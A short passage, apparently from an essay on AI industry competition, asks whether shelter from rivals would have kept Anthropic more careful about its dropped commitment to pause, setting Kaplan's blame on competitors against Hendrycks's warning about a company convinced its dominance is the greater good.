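Whether shelter from entry would have kept Anthropic more careful depends on why it dropped its commitment to pause. Kaplan blamed competitors, which suggests that a company without rivals might have kept the commitment. But Hendrycks warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right, shelter could make such a company more reckless. Meta also weakened its commitments, even though it was well behind the leaders, which somewhat favours Kaplan's explanation. But Anthropic has always had close rivals, so we can't tell from its record how it would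 behave without them.
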